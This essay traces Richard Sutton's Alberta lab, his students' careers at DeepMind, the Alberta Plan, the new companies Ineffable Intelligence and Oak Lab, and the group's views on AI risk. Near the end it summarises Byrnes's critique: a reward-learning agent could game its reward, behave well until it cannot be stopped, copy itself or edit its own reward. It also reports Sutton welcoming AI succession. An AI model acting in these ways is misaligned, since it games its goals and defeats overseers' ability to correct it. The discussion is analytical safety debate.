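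Snyder and Hemmadi asked why Google had closed DeepMind's Edmonton office but kept those in Montreal and Toronto. A spokesperson said Edmonton was the only one outside a Google building and so took more resources to run. Linke, who stressed that he was speculating from the outside, said the company may have wanted to concentrate on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, at the expense of other research. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier and alarmed Google's management.

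Both explanations could be true. Google may have cut long-term research to concentrate on language models, and chosen Edmonton for the cuts because of the cost of the building. But the closure is poor evidence that Google was giving up on reinforcement learning, since it kept the Montreal lab that Precup led. In November 2021, Sutton had told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that his work was long-term basic research and that both DeepMind and Alphabet understood this. After the closure, he said that he, Bowling and Pilarski would stay in Alberta.

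### What former students remember

In the university's 2017 article, Silver said he often felt that he had an "inner Rich Sutton" on his shoulder, advising him on his research. Hado van Hasselt, a former postdoctoral fellow of Sutton's who had moved to DeepMind, thought that perhaps the most important thing he had learned from Sutton was three rules for communicating: speak clearly, say important things first, and explain why you are saying them.

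Amii similarly describes Sutton deep in conversation with a student in an alcove, drinking a Diet Coke and gently challenging the student's ideas. He tells all his students to write their thoughts in a notebook and argue with them. He also started Amii's summer "Tea Time Talks", where students present unfinished ideas and he asks questions from the audience.

Most of these recollections come from articles celebrating an office opening or the Turing Award, where people are unlikely to criticize a supervisor. Still, they are fairly specific, and they mostly concern how to work and explain oneself. Van Hasselt had worked on reinforcement learning algorithms for more than a decade and in 2015 wrote a paper with Sutton on learning predictions with less computation, yet he chose to talk about clear speech. Such general lessons could have shaped Silver's later work without appearing in an algorithm.

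Silver also recalled that the head of the department had told him to drop computer Go because it was too difficult. This memory deserves more weight than the compliments because it does not flatter the university that published it. He called the advice well-intentioned, and said it taught him that people sometimes have to believe in their own ideas enough to ignore such advice. Alberta did give him the freedom to work on Go, and expert help from Müller.

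### Why DeepMind hired them

Silver had chosen both Go and reinforcement learning before he arrived in Edmonton. He told Lex Fridman that he discovered Go at university and wondered whether he could build a program that would play it better than he ever would. After five years in the games industry he took a year out to read, and one of the books he read was Sutton and Barto's textbook. The book matched his understanding of intelligence, so he wrote to Sutton and asked him to supervise a thesis on computer Go. Sutton, who had been seriously ill with cancer for some years, replied that he would be happy to if he was still alive. Silver also said he went to Alberta partly for its strong games group.

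Silver's friendship with Hassabis is older still. In Whipple's *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (2018), Silver recalls that they met at 15, when Hassabis would come up from London to win the prize money at junior chess tournaments in Suffolk. Shead's *David Silver* says they first met at Cambridge, where Hassabis reportedly taught Silver to play Go, but Silver's own account is more reliable. After university they worked together at the games company Elixir Studios. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) lists Silver among DeepMind's first employees in 2010. Shead reports more precisely that he consulted for the company from its inception and joined full-time in 2013, which fits with the research fellowship he began in 2011.

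By 2010 Hassabis had known Silver for almost 20 years and did not need Sutton to introduce them. Silver would probably have ended up at DeepMind in some role even if he had studied elsewhere, but it is less likely that he would have been as well prepared to lead AlphaGo. His doctorate was on much the same problem, and few places could have offered him both a founder of reinforcement learning and a Go specialist as supervisors.

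DeepMind's own interests might explain the other five names in the table, which an old friendship does not. The company has stressed reinforcement learning from the beginning. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had proposed in his 2008 doctoral thesis to measure a machine's intelligence by the reward it could earn across many environments. DeepMind also planned to test its programs on games, so it had good reason to recruit from Alberta whether or not Sutton was advising it. He or Silver may have recommended people, but the public accounts don't include who recommended whom. This explanation still partly involves Sutton's influence, because he did so much to establish the field that DeepMind wanted to hire from.

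Counting careers cannot settle the matter, partly because the count needs a baseline. Whipple reported that DeepMind had 700 employees at the end of 2018, 400 of them with doctorates, so the dozen or so Alberta graduates were probably a few percent of its researchers. Yet people with Alberta training made up 21 percent of the Atari authors and 15 percent of the AlphaGo authors. They were heavily over-represented on these two papers, even after allowing for the postdoctoral fellows included in the table. But both projects were about games, Alberta's speciality, and DeepMind published a lot of other work.

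A similar count for Toronto would include at least four authors who had studied or held research posts there: Mnih and Alex Graves on the Atari paper, and Maddison and Ilya Sutskever on the AlphaGo paper. Mnih belongs in both universities' totals, and author lists don't show how to divide the credit for him.

An account that starts from DeepMind's successes also leaves out the people who went elsewhere. Sutton's 2016 report names five people who had just finished doctorates in the lab and gives new positions for four of them: a post at Indiana University, a fellowship at Alberta, consulting in Edmonton and a job at Twitter. None of the four had gone to DeepMind, though White, who went to Indiana, joined its Edmonton office the next year.

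## What Sutton, his students and his colleagues say about the future of AI

Silver and several of Sutton's other close colleagues share his view of how AI research should proceed, but there is much less evidence that they share his view of what AI will mean for humanity. Sutton thinks people should welcome AI succession, in which the leading role in the world passes from humans to AI. Silver, his best-known student, and Barto, his doctoral supervisor and co-author, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

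### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a five-to-ten-year programme of basic research. The three professors, who were then leading DeepMind's Edmonton office, wanted to build agents that operate for a long time in a world far more complex than themselves. Such an agent learns only from its observations, actions and rewards, and it learns and plans at every step, with no separate training period. By contrast, a company trains a large language model (LLM) on a huge amount of text and usually fixes its weights before anyone uses it.

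The plan's basic agent has four parts. One summarizes past experience, another chooses actions, and a third estimates values. The fourth is a model that predicts the results of an action or an option, and the agent uses these predictions to plan. Sutton had worked on most of these ideas for decades. Options are important in the plan, though DeepMind's first Atari and Go programs did not use them. The last of the twelve steps, on agents that extend another agent's abilities, is closer to Pilarski's work on artificial limbs.

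According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, Sutton calls the plan a retreat, because it returns to the simplest settings in which each problem arises. In step 1, a program predicts a number from a fixed list of features while the right answer slowly drifts. It changes the weight of each feature by the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature's value on a standardized scale, y is the prediction and y* is the correct number. This resembles the TD rule, but every weight has its own step size αᵢ, and the program has to learn the step sizes too. Suppose a robot predicts its battery use from the slope of the floor and the colour of the walls. Both features equal 1, and the prediction is too low by 2. With a shared step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.2. If the robot has learned that wall colour is irrelevant and cut that step size to 0.001,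 the second weight rises by only 0.002.

Separate step sizes matter because neural networks that learn from one example at a time tend to overwrite what they already know, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable". Besides separate step sizes, he proposes continually adding units with random weights to the network and letting ordinary training determine which are useful.

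### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) made the case for this kind of research to a wider audience. Silver and Sutton argued that AI systems had nearly used up the best human data, and that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from it. They also thought that human judgement limits what a system can learn, because a system trained on people's ratings learns to produce answers the raters already think are good. *Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup* (Kahn, 2026) gives AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol as an example of the problem. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake, so they might well have marked it down, but it helped win the game.

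An agent that learns from experience would instead get its rewards from the consequences of its actions. An expert can judge a health assistant's advice before anyone follows it, but the assistant could also learn from how the user's heart rate and sleep change in the months after the advice is given. People's opinions still count if they are reporting a result. For example, someone who has eaten a cake provides better evidence about the recipe than an expert who has only read it.

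Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that AI can use experience to produce much more data from a small amount of human data. It's weaker evidence that AI can do without human data, since AlphaProof needed those first proofs and few activities can be checked as reliably as formal proofs.

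Much of what Silver and Sutton proposed to revive was Sutton's own work, including TD learning, options and Dyna. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton showed a Singapore audience a video of a baby exploring its toys, and Physics World describes Silver doing much the same in a talk. Precup shares their general direction. With Silver, Sutton and Satinder Singh, she wrote the 2021 article "Reward is enough", on the hypothesis that maximizing reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. In a lecture, *Never-Ending / Continual Reinforcement Learning*, she set out the aim of learning efficiently from a single stream of data, and thanked Sutton, Silver and Bowling among others.

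It is harder to say who persuaded whom. Silver has said that Sutton's textbook matched his own understanding of intelligence before the two had met. Sutton told Sequoia that he felt "vindicated" by Silver's programs AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without human games. The programs are strong evidence for the argument in Sutton's 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

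### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student David Silver have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, which is based in London, in November 2025. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, although it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a system that will discover everything from motor skills to science "in a world built to teach it", without any human data. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said he thought the LLM-based approach that most AI companies hope will lead to superintelligence would fail.

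Silver has recruited most of his team from outside Alberta. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reported in September that the new arrivals came from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish. Three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, were Silver's co-authors on the paper about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II.

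In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the virtual-reality pioneer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab, which shares its name with step 11 of the Alberta Plan. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton praising Keen but calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Cole (2026) says in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. DQN, the Atari program Silver worked on, depended on storing and replaying data.

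Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admitted to Sequoia that this is impossible with current memory chips. Sutton replied that computing improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would eventually need 20. This plan depends on that improvement continuing and on Sutton and Javed being able to build a 2,000-watt system now. Javed thinks they can with the right algorithm, but they are still developing it.

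### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed want agents to learn while they run because of what they call the big world hypothesis. An agent's world contains many other agents about as complex as itself, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. Its knowledge is a rough approximation, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. The agent therefore has to keep learning as it moves and as the world changes.

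The same reasoning applies to simulators. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation of the world is "microscopic", and Javed gave the example of a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. To train it in a simulator, engineers would first have to work out how echoes behave, then correct the simulator whenever it was wrong. Javed would rather the agent build and correct its own simulator from experience.

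The two were answering questions about artificial training data and self-driving cars, not about Silver's company. But if they are right, Ineffable's agent could master everything in the world its engineers built and still be unprepared for the real one. Silver had written with Sutton that earlier reinforcement-learning systems failed to move from simulation to reality.

Ineffable could answer that a simulated world need not be complete if the agent learns there how to learn and reason, and Huang and Lin say the agent will go on "learning endlessly". Huang also told Sutton that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads, with good results. Javed replied that this takes a large team of engineers for each problem. That is a strong objection to the amount of work involved, but in making it Javed concedes that the method can work.

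Silver is more radical than Sutton about human knowledge. Silver's company rules out human data, whereas Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed did not object to training a model on any amount of data beforehand, provided it can keep learning afterwards.

### Whether generative AI can make discoveries

Sutton took his criticism of LLMs further in a speech in June 2026. As The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports, he said that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. A generative model trained only to imitate examples can produce something new, he argued, but cannot evaluate it. "The novelty flickers into existence," he said, but it is lost if nothing recognizes its value.

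In 2026, AI systems, many of them with large language models (LLMs) at their core, solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Their proofs are new and correct, so systems built on LLMs can make discoveries. This is compatible with Sutton's view that systems which can check their results are "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples included AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming tool built on an LLM. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, often with rewards for answers that a program can verify, so the proofs can be seen as a success for Sutton's field.

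That reply is fair, but leading language models have been trained partly with reinforcement learning for years, so the original claim applies to hardly any of them, since few are "pure" in his sense. The proofs also count against two bolder statements. Sutton told Sequoia that nobody could get PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns, yet language models usually run with fixed weights. Silver's prediction that the LLM route will fail looks less likely to hold, at least in mathematics, where adding reinforcement learning to a model trained on human text has produced results well beyond what people knew.

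Sutton's better defence is that mathematics is an unusually easy case. In Go or in a formal proof, the program knows exactly what each step will lead to. In most of life an agent has to learn this, and Sutton told Sequoia that the field had "no instances" of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he expected someone to find a counterexample. Silver's team had built one years before, MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned without being given the rules. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system discovers for itself, such as an athlete's private sense of a particular movement. This version is more defensible, and the second half of the Alberta Plan is meant to provide such models.

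### AI succession

In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), Sutton suggests that people view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and so embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He compares the politics of AI with the politics of people, and in both he prefers decentralized cooperation to central control based on fear. According to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023), he told a 2023 conference that creating new beings as intelligent and powerful as humans is part of a long-standing human goal. When Lin raised the possibility that humans would become irrelevant, Sutton disagreed and said the world would become more exciting and interesting for them.

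The weak point in the argument is the step from "inevitable" to "welcome". An unavoidable change can still be bad, and people may be able to influence how it happens even if they cannot stop it.

### Who signed the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The listed signatories include Silver, Barto, and DeepMind's founders Hassabis and Legg. The organization said it had verified signatures by email or personal contact.

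Sutton had probably not signed the statement when it came out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Barto as "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, whose only other author is Sutton. For the standard textbook on AI in general, it lists both authors.

Signing the statement committed Silver and Barto to very little, since it gives no probability and proposes no policy. Silver has since founded a company to build superintelligence. But the statement does describe human extinction as a danger to be reduced, which is very different from Sutton's call to greet AI's rise with pride. Although Silver learned from Sutton, he was willing to acknowledge this risk publicly.

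### Safety in the 2025 essay

Sutton's position is more complicated than his talks suggest. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Silver accepted that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also wrote that such agents may be harder to understand once they stop thinking in human ways, and that a safe transition would surely need more research.

Silver and Sutton also proposed a way to keep such agents under control. A neural network would turn signals from the world into a reward suited to what the user wants. If the user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, a standard example of a badly chosen goal, signs of human concern would lead to a correction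 before it went too far. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee perfect alignment between the agent's goals and what people want.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this kind but thinks the plan would fail. One reason is that an agent may earn its reward in ways nobody wanted. For example, the fitness agent could strap the step counter to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise. Developers usually correct such behaviour by switching the agent off and changing the reward. Byrnes argues that this stops working once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction, because it could behave well until nobody could stop it.

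His other reason is that the agent's learned values can differ from the true reward in a new situation. An agent of this kind chooses plans by those values, which TD learning brings close to the true reward in familiar situations. The reward will correct the values after the agent has acted, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or to edit its own reward. People do something similar when they never try an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they value not being addicted.

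Byrnes's argument is theoretical, and it depends on agents that plan far better than those of 2025 and have goals that a correction would frustrate. But Silver and Sutton hope to build such agents, and their essay doesn't address how to handle one that resists correction. In their paperclip example, they assume that people will notice the problem in time and still be able to change the reward.

Silver and Sutton's third safety argument was that AI might improve itself more slowly because real experiments take time. This argument applies better to Oak Lab than to Ineffable, because Ineffable's simulated worlds can run much faster than the real one.

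Byrnes adds that Sutton denies hoping for human extinction, and considers him mistaken rather than malicious.

### Bowling, Pilarski and Precup

In the Alberta Plan, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski wrote that every powerful technology can be abused, but that they were convinced more complex and far-sighted intelligence would "overall be good for the world". This general optimism about AI does not show that Bowling or Pilarski holds Sutton's more controversial views, because someone could share it and still reject succession or think the risk of extinction deserves urgent work.

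Precup's lecture and her article with Silver and Sutton are evidence of what she wants to build, but not of how dangerous she thinks it would be. Müller, Szepesvári and Schuurmans did not write the Alberta Plan or the 2025 essay, and working in the same department as Sutton for years is not evidence of what they think about AI risk.
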